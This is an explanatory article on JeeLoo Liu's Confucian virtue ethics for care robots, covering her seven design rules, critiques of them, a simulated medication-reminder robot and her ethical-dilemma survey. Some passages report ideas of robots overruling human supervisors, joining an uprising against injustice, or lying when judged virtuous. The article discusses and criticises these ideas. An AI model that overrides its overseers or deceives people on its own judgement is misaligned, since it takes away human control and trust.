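# JeeLoo Liu on care robots, human judgement and Confucian virtue ethics

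## Care robots, machine ethics and Liu's project

JeeLoo Liu is a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, who works on Chinese philosophy and the philosophy of mind. She argues that designers should give autonomous care robots a set of virtues from Confucian ethics and train them on what people say a robot ought to do in hard cases. The main text is her conference paper *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Care Robots and Confucian Virtue Ethics* (2022). Liu uses "human in the loop" to mean that people's judgements become training data, whereas in engineering it often means that a person watches a machine at work and can step in. Liu's robot may be alone with the patient when it acts on those judgements.

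Care robots help look after old, ill or disabled people, at home or in an institution. They monitor patients' condition, hand out medicine, lift people who cannot move by themselves and provide company. They are one kind of social robot, a robot that interacts with people. Robots that greet hotel guests are another. According to the World Economic Forum's *How can we design social robots in the most ethical and equitable way?* (2026), hospitals and care homes used social robots during the COVID-19 pandemic to help control infection, keep people physically apart and make isolation easier to bear.

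Ageing societies want care robots mainly because they are short of carers. Japan has the world's fastest-ageing population and may lack about 570,000 care workers by 2040, according to Chiba University. A team there led by Sayuri Suwa, a professor of nursing, surveyed 4,890 older adults, relatives, care staff and robot developers, and published the findings online in September 2025. The team asked whether they would like a home-care robot when they needed care, whether they would use one for a family member, and which personal data they would let it share. The results come from 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 developers.

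Suwa's team found people broadly open to the idea. Respondents under 65 were the most willing, so the people most likely to need such a robot soon were among the less willing. Women were slightly more positive than men, and people who followed news about robots were more positive than those who did not. Trust in whoever receives the data mattered a good deal. About 80% of users would share vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40 to 50% were comfortable sharing them with robotics companies. These findings concern whether people would accept a robot in the home, while Liu's questions concern the decisions it has to make once it is there.

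### Artificial moral agents

If a thermometer gives a wrong reading, its maker is to blame, but responsibility is harder to assign when a robot decides whether to call an ambulance, because its maker may never have foreseen the situation. Machine ethics is the study of what moral principles such a machine should follow. In *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, Liu (2023) distinguishes this from the professional ethics of engineers and seeks a code that governs the machine's own reasoning. Following the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, she argues that if autonomous machines are going to do things that matter morally, it is prudent to design them to act well.

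An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes moral decisions by principles or traits built into its design. The term does not imply that the machine has feelings or free will. Liu accepts that robots cannot have the moral feelings humans are born with, but thinks a "functional" ethics is enough to make them artificial moral agents. A robot with such an ethics weighs a situation, acts on moral principles and can justify its action by them. One may well object that this is agency in name only. But that dispute is not urgent for the patient on the bathroom floor, because the robot's choice affects her in the same way whatever we call it.

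Liu takes her account of how to build such a thing from a 2005 paper by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, who divide the possible methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. One situation a care robot might face is an old man saying he doesn't want the evening tablets it has brought him.

In top-down design, engineers first choose an ethical theory. They work out what information and procedures a computer would need to follow it, then build the parts that supply them. The robot deduces what to do in a new situation from its general principles. For example, if one principle is that a patient of sound mind may refuse treatment, the robot puts the tablets away when such a patient refuses them. But if the robot must also never let a patient come to harm, the two principles conflict whenever going without the tablets would harm the patient.

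In a 2014 experiment that Liu describes, the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues produced a problem of this kind. Their robot followed a rule close to the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Other robots played humans in danger of falling into a hole. The robot always avoided the hole when it was alone, and it rescued the "human" when only one was in danger. When two were in danger, it took too long to choose in almost half of the trials, and both fell in. Two residents of a care home who call for help at the same moment would pose much the same problem. Liu grants that extra rules for choosing in a dilemma could fix this, so the result is evidence against very short lists of rules more than against top-down design as such.

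In bottom-up design, the robot learns by trial and error instead of starting with an ethical theory. Its designers reward the kind of behaviour they want until it has worked out a code of its own. Liu compares this to the way children build character. Our robot might discover that the old man takes his tablets if it asks again after tea. It might also discover that he takes them if it crushes them into the jam. If the reward is for tablets swallowed, nothing in the method marks the second approach as worse than the first. Allen, Smit and Wallach doubted that this kind of learning could by itself produce agents able to handle the more complex dilemmas of daily life.

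A hybrid approach builds some general principles or traits into the robot and lets it learn the rest. A robot with a built-in disposition to be trustworthy would not consider the jam. It would still have to learn, from examples and practice, how long to wait before asking again, what tone to take, and when a refusal is serious enough to call the doctor.

Liu chooses the hybrid. Her robot has a fixed set of traits and a large databank of what virtuous people have done, or would do, in many kinds of situation. It is supposed to draw on these examples to make new decisions that fit its traits. Liu calls her argument largely conceptual and leaves the algorithms aside, so engineers would have to work out how the robot gets from good examples to a good decision about the tablets. She also admits that a databank of trustworthy behaviour alone would be daunting to put together.

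### Virtue ethics and the Confucian virtues

Talk of "traits" and "virtuous people" comes from virtue ethics, the view that the right action is what a person of good character would do in the situation. Virtue ethics counts honesty or courage as settled habits that a person shows across many circumstances. A follower of Immanuel Kant asks instead what duty requires, and a utilitarian asks which action has the best results for everyone it affects.

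Liu's case for virtuous robots draws on Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and his colleagues, who argued in 2019 that people might find such robots easier to understand and deal with than robots that follow duties or calculate results. Their reason is that stable traits explain what an agent has done and help others predict what it will do next. A woman with dementia can get used to her robot's patience even though she cannot study the rules in its software. The argument holds only if the robot's traits are stable and consistent, and whether anyone can make them so is an engineering question.

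Liu is interested in the character of the machine, whereas much of the writing on virtue and robots looks at the human side of the relationship. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), for example, treats the moral agent as possibly a human, a robot or both, but describes attention to the human's attitude as part of the appeal of virtue ethics.

Liu takes the virtues she wants for robots from Confucius, a Chinese teacher who lived from 551 to 479 BC. His followers gathered his sayings and conversations in a short book, the *Analects*, and Liu draws her rules for robots from it. Two later Confucians also matter to her. Mencius, in the fourth century BC, held that everyone is born with the beginnings of virtue, which he called sprouts. Xunzi, in the third century BC, held that human nature is bad and that people become good only by conscious effort.

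One of Confucius's chief disciples said that loyalty and reciprocity were the single thread running through the master's teaching. Liu reads loyalty (*zhong*) as faithfulness to the duties of one's role rather than obedience to a superior. Her evidence includes Confucius's description of a prime minister called Ziwen as loyal. Ziwen lost his office three times, showed no resentment, and each time explained his policies to his successor.

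Reciprocity (*shu*) means not imposing on others what one would not want for oneself. This is the Golden Rule in negative form, and Liu prefers it to the positive form because people agree more about what they do not want than about what they want.

Humaneness (*ren*), which Liu also translates as "humanity", is the central virtue of the tradition. The translator Peimin Ni counts 109 uses of the word in the *Analects*, yet Confucius rarely defines it and hardly ever grants that anyone has it. Liu bases her reading on a passage in which a humane person, wishing to stand, helps others to stand. She takes the virtue to mean helping others become better people, which demands more than kindness.

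Righteousness (*yi*) is judging and doing what is appropriate in a particular situation. In Chinese, the word sounds the same as the word for "appropriate". Liu treats righteousness as a virtue of the intellect because it takes judgement to see what is appropriate.

Liu leaves out filial piety, the devotion that children owe their parents, because a robot is not anyone's child. The omission may surprise readers, since in Confucian ethics morality begins in the family and these robots look after old people. She turns the other four virtues, along with trustworthiness, humility and respectfulness, into seven design rules.

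### How the project developed

Liu studied philosophy at National Taiwan University, took a doctorate in the philosophy of mind at the University of Rochester in 1993, and has taught at Fullerton since 2005. She turned to robots late in her career, after writing mostly on the mind and on Chinese metaphysics and ethics. She based the first of her rules for robots on her reading of loyalty as faithfulness to a role, which comes from a textbook on Chinese philosophy that she published in 2006.

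The first paper on robots in the publication list on California State University, Fullerton's *JeeLoo Liu, Ph. D* is "Confucian Robotic Ethics", which appeared in Chinese translation in the journal *Thought and Culture* in 2018. Scholars in China soon began debating it, well before the English text was in print. *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (侯, 2022), a Japanese survey of work on AI ethics in China between July 2017 and January 2021, includes this debate.

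Liu became an Andrew Carnegie Fellow in 2019 with a project of almost the same name, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *JeeLoo Liu*. Each of that year's 32 fellows received up to $200,000. By the second year of her fellowship, she was working on a book about building sociable robots that would be aware of themselves and have a conscience, according to California State University, Fullerton's *Designing Ethical Robots*. She described a future in which robots would care for senior citizens, play with children, wait at tables and give legal advice.

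Liu's next papers were about what a robot would need inside it to be moral. On 31 January 2020 a Taiwanese website on AI published two of her articles, one on why the design of moral robots must include emotions and one on how to apply Xunzi's virtue ethics to robots. The date comes from *劉紀璐 博士* (2024), National Central University's page introducing her as a speaker. She developed both ideas in longer papers in 2021. The paper on Xunzi appeared in Chinese in the journal *Social Sciences*. The paper on emotion, for that year's International Conference on Social Robotics, argues that social robots need a kind of substitute emotion modelled on Confucian moral feelings.

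Care robots became the main focus of Liu's project in 2022. On 9 March, according to her personal website, *JeeLoo Liu*, she and Yu Bai, a computer engineer at Fullerton, launched an online survey on ethical dilemmas for healthcare and disaster-relief robots. She presented some of the results at the International Conference on Social Robotics, held in Florence from 13 to 16 December. The paper is on pages 674 to 688 of the second volume of the proceedings, and some lists date it to 2023. In it, Liu first presents what respondents want from a care robot and then explains how Confucian virtue ethics can meet those expectations.

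The English version of "Confucian Robotic Ethics" came out on 7 March 2023 as a chapter in a collection on data ethics. It was published after the other text, but its ideas are older. The newest work in its bibliography dates from 2019, and an encyclopedia entry from autumn 2017 is still listed as forthcoming. Liu does not use the survey in the chapter. She takes some of her examples from health care, but she tests her rules mainly on runaway trolley cases and means them for any robot that lives among people. She had therefore chosen the virtues before she asked anyone what a care robot should do, so the survey could show whether people's wishes fit her list but was not the source of it.

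Liu's 2024 journal articles are about the Confucian philosophers Wang Yangming and Zhu Xi, but she has continued to speak about robots, mostly to audiences in Taiwan. The speaker's page from 2024 includes a recording of her talk "Virtue and Affect for Future Social Robots: A Confucian Proposal", whose title links her work on virtues with her work on emotion. On 21 May 2025 she gave a keynote lecture, "Confucian Robot Ethics — The Manifestation of the Virtue of Humaneness", at a conference at National Central University. The programme, National Central University's *Challenges in AI Ethics* (2025), also lists a round table on robots for long-term care the following afternoon, with other speakers.

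## Liu's seven Confucian rules for robots

Liu derives each of her seven rules, labelled CR1 to CR7, from one virtue. Confucius left no numbered code of conduct, and she grants that deriving one from the *Analects* requires a "liberal interpretation" of the text.

CR1, which comes from loyalty to one's role, requires a robot to fulfil its assigned role "first and foremost". Besides the story of Ziwen, Liu relies on Confucius's remark that someone who does not hold a post should not meddle in its business. She also cites a line in the *Zuozhuan*, an ancient Chinese chronicle, that ranks guarding one's station above guarding the Way, the moral order that Confucians hope to bring about. The idea is that the Way depends on many people each doing their own part, so nobody has to aim at the whole order.

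Liu puts the rule about role first because she worries about machines with too much power. Any machine does its task in ordinary conditions, so the rule matters mainly when a robot meets an emergency that its programmers did not foresee. A care robot should then keep caring for its patient and not start judging whether the patient's life is worth preserving.

The weak point of CR1 is the word "assigned". In Liu's account of human loyalty, a role carries moral duties, and a loyal minister offers his ruler counsel instead of blind obedience. A robot's role is whatever its maker or owner specifies. Unless someone includes moral duties in that role, whether a robot following CR1 acts well depends on the person who assigns the role. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) also propose a role-based Confucian ethics for robots. A later paper by Zhu's group, quoted in Seok's *Digital Confucius and Virtuous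 AI* (2024), ties a robot's responsibilities to the relationships that go with its role. That would give a care robot duties to the patient as well as to the task.

CR2 comes from reciprocity. A robot has no desires, so it cannot consider what it would hate to suffer. Liu therefore gives it a scale of human preferences. She takes the mechanism from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1967 described a machine with a "preference function" that ranks possible outcomes. The ranking is a partial ordering, so it may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. The machine can also learn from experience, and it has sensors that detect damage to its body, an outcome it ranks very low. In Liu's version, harm to human beings ranks low too. The robot must not bring about what people least want if it has another option.

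This differs somewhat from the Confucian test, in which a person who practises reciprocity asks what she herself would not want. The robot instead looks up what people in general do not want, so a patient with unusual dislikes gets little protection unless the robot learns hers. The wording is also weaker than Liu intends. She says that under CR2 a robot should never harm a person by choice, but the rule excludes only the outcome at the bottom of the scale. A robot that could break a man's arm, bruise it or leave it alone could choose to bruise it and still satisfy the rule.

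CR3 requires the robot to speak and act in a trustworthy way. Confucius says that the exemplary person (*junzi*, his term for someone of fully developed character) takes loyalty and trustworthiness as first principles. Liu rejects the flat ban on lying that Kant would have wanted, because she thinks a lie is sometimes more virtuous. Her robot should copy trustworthy people, including the exceptions they make. She wants this virtue to assure us that robots will not deceive us, but we cannot be quite as sure of that if they may occasionally lie.

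CR4 requires the robot to assess each situation flexibly and choose the most appropriate action. The rule is based on the virtue of righteousness and comes from a saying that the exemplary person is not absolutely for or against anything but does what is right. CR4 is probably the most Confucian of the rules. It is also the least useful to an engineer because it gives no method for finding the appropriate action.

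CR5 requires humble speech and manners, and CR6 requires respect for the task and for whoever the robot is talking to. Mencius counted humility and respect among the sprouts of virtue, and Liu treats them as the basis of etiquette. These rules forbid robots to swear or behave insolently. Designers could test for such behaviour more easily than for anything else on the list.

CR7, which comes from humaneness, requires the robot to help people who are trying to become morally better and to refuse to help with projects that bring out the worst in them. Liu bases the refusal on a saying that the exemplary person helps others to realise what is good in them and not what is bad. The robot gives this help only when asked, so it does not try to make its owner kinder on its own initiative. It still has to recognise evil projects, which people rarely describe as evil when the projects are their own.

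CR7 gives way to CR1 and CR2. Apart from this and the priority of role, Liu does not rank the rules. In *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, where she announced her later research, she asked readers which virtue they thought more important when loyalty conflicts with humaneness, or honesty with loyalty, so she evidently regarded the order as unfinished.

### The case against Asimov, Kant and utilitarianism

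Liu uses two thought experiments to compare her rules with rival codes. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get away. A robot can pull a lever to send the trolley down another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the robot is standing beside a heavy man on a bridge over the track, and can save the five only by pushing him in front of the trolley. Most people would pull the lever but not push the man.

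Asimov's first law gives no usable answer to either case. The robot may not injure the one person or let the five come to harm, so the law forbids whatever it does. Asimov later added a law that overrides the others and forbids harming humanity as a whole. Liu thinks this makes things worse, because it would oblige a robot to kill people who carried a virus deadly enough to wipe out mankind, and because people have used the good of "humanity" to justify eugenics and ethnic cleansing.

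Kant held that acts have moral worth only when people do them from duty, a view that seems to suit a machine without sympathies. Liu adapts two of his principles: a robot should choose only options that could be a law for all robots, and it should never treat people merely as means. The robot would not push the man, since that would use him as a means, but she expects it to freeze at the lever. People can often tell by intuition whether everyone could act as they propose to, but a robot would need a huge databank of what would happen if all robots did the same. A Kantian would object that the test requires no such forecast, only that one can consistently will a principle for everyone.

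Liu also repeats an argument by Tonkens that building Kantian robots would be un-Kantian. A moral agent in Kant's sense is free and makes its own laws, so anyone who builds one to take orders is treating it merely as a means. This objection would be serious if someone had built such an agent, but a robot with only a functional ethics is not a moral agent in Kant's sense.

A utilitarian robot would do whatever brings the most benefit, or prevents the most harm, to everyone involved. It would pull the lever and, with no other principle to stop it, push the man. Liu fears that it would do far worse things just as readily, because it lacks the feelings and self-interest that hold people back when they reason as utilitarians.

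She also cites a 2016 study in which Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked people about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Participants preferred a car for themselves that protected its passengers, and Liu concludes that the public would resist utilitarian robots. She may be right, but the same participants thought the utilitarian cars were the most moral. Under Liu's rule CR1, a car keeps its driver safe and does not swerve into a tree to spare a school bus, so her rules produce the kind of car participants would rather buy.

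### The trolley under the seven rules

Under Liu's rules, whether a robot should pull the lever depends on its job. If it drives the trolley or works for the railway, its role obliges it to pull the lever and cause the least harm it can. A robot passing by has no such duty, so CR2 inclines it to do nothing, and the five die. On the footbridge, no robot should push the man, whatever its role. Liu wants robots in the foreseeable future to choose inaction whenever action and inaction would both do harm.

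Most people would pull the lever, so many will find the passer-by's restraint callous. But there is a case for it, because a robot can misread an emergency outside its own work, and few of us want a robot built for cleaning floors to operate railway points.

The verdicts do not follow from the rules as easily as Liu suggests. When the robot driver pulls the lever, it brings one person what he least wants, although it could have left the lever alone, so CR1 must outrank CR2. But suppose a railway safety robot, whose role is to prevent deaths on the line, is on the footbridge. Pushing the man would prevent four deaths on balance, yet Liu says the robot must not push him, which requires CR2 to outrank CR1.

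A principle close to Kant's could separate the cases, since the death on the side track is a side effect, whereas the robot on the bridge would be using the heavy man as a means. None of the seven rules contains that principle. Liu might answer that no railway employee's role includes throwing people off bridges. This is true, but it means that CR1 leaves much of the moral judgement to whoever defines the role.

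*A Confucian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* uses Confucian ethics to propose a quite different machine. It would build in partiality towards family members, on the ground that Confucianism treats such partiality as a fundamental part of morality. Liu's rules leave out filial piety, and none of them requires a car to favour its owner's mother over a stranger.

### Would the rules keep people safe, and are they still virtue ethics?

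Liu thinks CR2 is more flexible than Asimov's first law because physical harm need not be at the bottom of the scale. People might rank radical injustice lower. In that case, she writes, robots with suitable roles and the right ranking could conceivably take part in an uprising against injustice and abuse. Yet in her conclusion she says that CR2 would stop robots from deliberately sacrificing any human being for any greater good.

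She cannot hold both positions, because a violent uprising sacrifices some people for a greater good, and "injustice" is at least as open to interpretation as the "humanity" she objects to in Asimov. How well CR2 protects people depends entirely on its ranking. A designer could permanently rank death and serious injury lowest, but that would bring back something close to Asimov's first law, including its dilemmas.

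It is also unclear whether a list of rules still counts as virtue ethics. Liu herself says that Confucian ethics builds character and is not a system of rules. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) say in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* that virtue ethics by nature cannot be codified. CR1, CR2 and CR7 look like ordinary rules, with exceptions and an order of priority much like Asimov's. CR3 to CR6 only tell the robot to be trustworthy, flexible, humble and respectful, and it has to learn elsewhere what this involves.

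Liu wants her databank of virtuous conduct to supply the content of the rules. If the robot really learns from the examples, she can fairly claim to be doing virtue ethics. But somebody has to decide who is virtuous before recording what they do, and the rules don't help with that decision.

### Virtue without feeling

Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) argue in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?* that a robot can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous. They work from Aristotle, for whom a virtuous person does the right thing, with the right feelings and in the right way. Robots have no feelings, but defenders of moral machines would call a test that requires them unfair to anything that is not human. Constantinescu and Crisp therefore put feelings aside and ask whether a robot could meet the other conditions.

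They imagine a child in the path of a vehicle who might be pushed to safety by a person, a robot, or, accidentally, a stone rolling down a mountainside. If the robot has a general aim such as protecting children and must work out on the spot what this requires, they accept that it acts more like the person than the stone. They even allow that it might soon act with knowledge and choose the action for its own sake, though it would still lack a firm character, which we can judge only by looking at a life as a whole.

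A robot would also lack the right kind of reasons. Someone who returns a lost wallet while longing to keep it has self-control, whereas a virtuous person is glad to return it. A robot calculates an answer from its data and is neither tempted nor glad. Constantinescu and Crisp add that virtue needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. People acquire it by living, and nobody can write it down as a set of rules. A robot could have at most a "functional" version. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (phronesis is Greek for practical wisdom) similarly argues that even artificial agents that act exactly like a virtuous human lack the felt experience needed to act for the right reasons.

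Liu can accept most of this, since she claims only a functional ethics for robots. She disagrees with Constantinescu and Crisp about what to do with such machines. They want people to use robots in social roles with due caution or not at all, because the robots lack the moral understanding that some of these roles require. Liu expects robots to take on the roles anyway and wants them to behave well when they do. *Clockwork Courage* (Okamoto 2023), a defence of virtuous robots, starts from a similar need for robots whose tasks affect human well-being to have some internal mechanism that regulates what they do.

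One of Constantinescu and Crisp's points is a problem for Liu's proposal, though. They say that there is no fixed body of ethical truths on which to train a machine, whether in textbooks or in examples of human responses, and Liu's databank consists of such examples. She needs to explain why these particular ones deserve to be copied. If she answers that virtuous people gave them, she still has to explain how she knows those people were virtuous.

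*Virtues for AI* offers another way to avoid the objection, arguing that AI systems are so unlike people that they need "artificial virtues" of their own. Liu's robots would then not have to be compared with Aristotle's good man, but she would also have less reason to consult a book about human character.

Another objection comes from the *Analects*, where Confucius says that the exemplary person "is not a vessel", meaning a utensil with one limited use. According to Seok, many Confucian scholars infer that a Confucian machine is a contradiction in terms, since a program is a tool and virtue cannot be programmed. Seok responds that designers should rely less on rules and instead train a system to recognise the duties of its role and let it develop dispositions through its dealings with particular people.

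Liu's learning mechanism fits that answer, but CR1 does not. It deliberately confines the robot to one job, which makes the robot very much like a vessel. Yet Liu takes CR4 and the refusal in CR7 from sayings about the person who is not a vessel. She could reply that a polite robot with one job is safer than a robot designed to be a sage, but then she should expect less of CR4, because a robot that limited would not have much judgement.

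Liu has also tried to give robots a substitute for feeling. Her 2021 paper on emotion calls it "ersatz" emotion and relies on functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects. On this view, a robot has ersatz commiseration if the sight of someone in pain puts it into a state that makes it stop and help, whether or not it feels anything.

The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal designed robots whose emotions serve the robot's own "well-being". Many designers favour empathy, which Liu considers the wrong model. She starts instead from the four feelings that Mencius saw as the sprouts of virtue: commiseration, shame or disgust, respect and deference, and a sense of right and wrong. She contrasts these with natural emotions such as anger, and quotes Xunzi's warning that people who indulge their inborn envy and hatred fall into violence and crime.

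Xunzi, the subject of Liu's other 2021 paper on robots, suits her purpose partly because he thought goodness came from effort and was not inborn. A robot's goodness would also come from effort, by its makers.

Ersatz emotions would fill a gap in Liu's earlier argument. She feared the utilitarian robot because it lacked the feelings that restrain people, but her own robot lacked them too. A working substitute for commiseration might make the robot hesitate before doing harm. This would not satisfy Constantinescu and Crisp, who think a robot with ersatz shame would still only behave as if it were ashamed.

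### An attempt to compute character

Liu gives no algorithm, but Ramanayake and Nallur have programmed a simulated robot with a similar structure, combining a fixed character with a store of examples. The robot reminds an elderly resident to take her medicine. She puts off the reminder, then acknowledges it but does not take the medicine. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose, or report it to a care worker elsewhere. Its built-in rules are to obey her and to report any dose that she acknowledges but does not take.

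The robot scores each option's effect on her autonomy from −1 to 1. Obeying her gets 1, recording the dose gets 0.5 and reporting it gets −0.7. Each further reminder lowers the score for reminding by 0.1. The robot also estimates her well-being, which falls as the medicine becomes more important and the missed doses add up. Then it looks up the three most similar stored cases, which contain the opinions of a practitioner with over ten years in elder care.

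The robot may break a rule only if these opinions favour doing so and the action fits its character. Its character consists of three numbers: a weight for autonomy, a weight for well-being and a willingness to take risks. If the robot is considering breaking a rule for the sake of well-being, the action must not push the autonomy score below (C − 10)/10, where C is the weight for autonomy. A weight of 9 sets the limit at −0.1, so the robot can sacrifice very little autonomy, while a weight of 3 lowers the limit to −0.7.

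Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters on six versions of the problem. When a missed dose could be fatal, as with insulin, all four robots reported it as soon as they could. They differed when the drug was a painkiller and she had missed no earlier doses. A robot that valued autonomy and tolerated risk recorded the dose after two more reminders. A more cautious robot with the same regard for autonomy kept reminding her. After she had twice acknowledged a reminder and done nothing, the robot that put well-being first called the care worker.

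Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for a robot that kept asking the resident to take a drug of little importance. These ratings are weak evidence that the robots acted well, because the ethicists took each robot's character into account. One ethicist thought that two robots whose character favoured autonomy should have stayed truer to it by overriding the expert's advice to call the care worker, even though the resident had already missed two doses of a medicine she needed. Ramanayake and Nallur do not intend the system for real-world use.

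Still, it is a small working model of traits plus a databank, and a care home could adjust it by changing a few numbers or cases. Its traits, such as a weight of 9 for autonomy, are simpler than Liu's loyalty and humaneness. The robot applies them by calculating utilities, the kind of reasoning she hoped to avoid. An engineer who tried to program CR2 with a preference function would probably build something similar.

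## What "human in the loop" means in Liu's survey

Ramanayake and Nallur supplied their robot with the opinions of an elder-care practitioner. Liu wants judgements from the public and designed her online survey to collect them.

In Liu's survey, the humans "in the loop" are the respondents. They label examples for a machine to learn from, unlike a nurse who supervises a robot through a camera and could stop it before it hands over the wrong tablets. The survey's website, California State University, Fullerton's *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots*, uses Robert Monarch's definition of the method. His 2021 handbook covers any strategy for combining human and machine intelligence in AI applications. One such strategy is to gather training data with simple web forms, as Liu's survey does.

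The nurse can correct a mistake as it happens, but someone who filled in a web form years earlier will never know that the robot made one. However, a robot that needs a nurse to watch it all day saves the nurse little time. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn points out in *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024) that the argument that care robots let people stay in their own homes longer assumes the robots do not need permanent supervision.

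Liu makes the same assumption in her survey. In some of its disaster scenarios, the robot has to act without supervision because the situation is urgent. In others, a person gives the robot a direct order that conflicts with its own standard of right and wrong, and respondents decide whether it should obey. If most respondents prefer the robot's own judgement, the data labellers will be training it to overrule its human supervisor.

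### What the survey asks

Yu Bai, the computer engineer, helped Liu set up the survey in Qualtrics, a web tool for questionnaires. Julien Rouvere, a data analyst at Fullerton, programmed the automatic analysis of the answers. The university's review board for research on people approved the project. Anyone could take part anonymously, in English, Spanish, or Chinese in traditional or simplified characters.

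The survey has four sets of 15 scenarios, and each set takes about ten minutes. One set is about assisted suicide. Another is about honesty, including white lies that would spare the robot's owner distress and lies that would hide a crime. In the rescue set, respondents judge whom a robot should save first, and whether age, sex, social status, merit, the number of people or their chance of survival should count. The last set covers disaster response. Respondents can choose which sets to answer, though Liu asks them to finish any set they start.

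California State University, Fullerton published the consent form under the same title as the website. According to the form, the project aims to record differences of region, culture, age and sex, so respondents give their age, sex, location and family's cultural background, and state whether they work in health care or disaster response. They are not asked whether they receive care themselves, and the form states that no health histories will be collected. Liu can therefore compare health care workers with other respondents, but not people who depend on a carer with people who do not.

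The introduction to the assisted-suicide set states that a robot must obey its master, must not harm a human being and must not break the law, and that the law forbids assisted suicide. Respondents then decide whether the robot may "bend the rules" in each case. Several countries permit assisted dying in some form, so this introduction may push some respondents towards an answer they would not give about their own country. Its rules also resemble Asimov's laws more than Liu's seven rules, none of which requires obedience to a master.

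Anyone who turns these answers into data has to be careful, because "yes" means different things in different scenarios. In ten of the 15, the patient asks to die. In four, relatives give the order, and in one the robot would act secretly on a wish the patient expressed before losing consciousness. A "yes" therefore sometimes supports a patient's choice and sometimes a family's authority over a patient. In 14 scenarios "yes" means the robot helps to end a life, but in the other it means the robot disobeys the family and tries to save one.

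In the Florence paper's abstract, Liu describes the survey as a poll on which virtues people would like care robots to show. The abstract doesn't give the number of respondents or the share who chose each answer, so it doesn't show how widely people want any particular virtue.

Liu's argument that Confucian ethics can meet people's expectations also needs a step linking the survey answers to the virtues. The assisted-suicide questions ask whether the robot should obey and do not mention virtues. A respondent who answers "no" may value the patient's life above obedience, or may think that robots should keep to the law, that the patient could change his mind, or that no machine should ever kill anyone. Robots designed around these reasons would behave differently. One that kept to the law, for instance, would help patients to die wherever the law allowed it.

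Reasons are easier to give in writing. Developers of general AI models now use written principles as well as people's ratings of the models' answers. Anthropic's "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026) replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways.

### From a web form to a robot

Suppose a woman in Madrid opens the survey in Spanish. She gives her age and the other details, reads about a healthy man of 92 who asks his care robot to help him die, and answers that it should refuse. The form records her answer, and Rouvere's program includes it in the analysis. Liu and her colleagues did the work up to this point.

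The remaining steps were plans. An engineer would pair the description of the case with the answer "refuse", do the same for every other scenario, train an algorithm on the pairs, and install the result in a robot. According to California State University, Fullerton, the algorithm was to be designed once there was a large set of data. The university's list of Liu's publications up to 2024 includes no later paper on the survey and none on a robot that learned from it.

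Some of the missing work is difficult because the robot would have to generalise from very few cases. With 60 scenarios, the algorithm would have only 60 situations to learn from, however many people answered. More respondents would give Liu a better estimate of what people think about the man of 92, but the robot would still have no example of a man of 92 who makes the same request while drunk.

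The survey also tells respondents that the man is of sound mind, has no close relatives and is not seriously ill, all of which a robot would have to discover. A robot in his bedroom might hear him say at two in the morning that he has had enough. Before it could use the woman's answer, it would have to work out whether he was asking for help to die or complaining about the noise next door.

Disagreement is another problem. If 60% of respondents said the robot should refuse and 40% said it should obey, an engineer could record the majority's answer and discard the rest. The algorithm could instead learn that opinion is divided, but the robot would still have to refuse or obey. Since the survey records cultural background, designers could also train separate robots for separate cultures. They would then have to decide which robot to send to a Chinese family in California, whose members may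 disagree.

There also isn't yet much of a loop, because people give their judgements only once. The website mentions "active learning", in which a machine selects the examples it classifies with the least certainty for people to label next. But Liu's scenarios were fixed before any machine had learned anything, and according to the consent form there will be no follow-up survey. A fuller version of the method would use the algorithm's mistakes to choose new questions for the public.

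### Other ways to use human judgement

Liu's Florence paper cites two earlier projects that had more data and made more progress. One is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. In 2018 Edmond Awad and his colleagues reported on about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Most people preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength between cultures, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

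The Moral Machine website generated its dilemmas by varying features such as the age and number of the people at risk, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. Liu wrote her scenarios as short stories that include the family ties and money worries missing from the Moral Machine. A Confucian has good reason to want these details, but the stories differ from one another in many ways at once. If people refuse the healthy man of 92 and accept a cancer patient of 72, the illness is the likely reason, but the scenarios also differ in age, sex and pain.

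Liu's project lacks a way to turn survey answers into a machine's decisions. Several of the Moral Machine researchers helped to build one in another 2018 paper, written with other computer scientists. They used the answers of 1.3 million visitors to model each person's preferences. Given a new dilemma, their system predicts how these people would choose and combines the predictions in a kind of election. This showed that a machine can use a survey to decide cases that nobody voted on, but it leaves open whether an election is the right way to decide them.

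The other project is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. Users typed in an action and Delphi returned a moral verdict. It had learned from about 1.7 million examples of moral judgements, many of them made by workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Liu's survey could not produce nearly as many labels.

Colin Allen, one of the philosophers from whom Liu takes her account of machine ethics, soon found a serious failure in Delphi. When he asked whether he should commit genocide if it made everybody happy, the first version answered that he should. A version released a few weeks later answered that it was wrong and added a warning. But in September 2023 Delphi still rejected killing one person to save "100,000" and accepted killing one to save "a hundred thousand". The people who labelled the examples did not believe that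 the way a number is written could make a killing right. A care robot that had learned in the same way might treat two patients differently because they phrased the same request differently.

Delphi's judgements also reflected the outlook of the people who labelled its examples, who were largely American. It rated hiring a stranger over an equally qualified relative as reasonable, and hiring the relative as wrong. Many people brought up with Confucian ideas about family would disagree. Because Liu's survey uses several languages and includes a question about cultural background, it could at least reveal such a difference before a designer builds one view into a robot.

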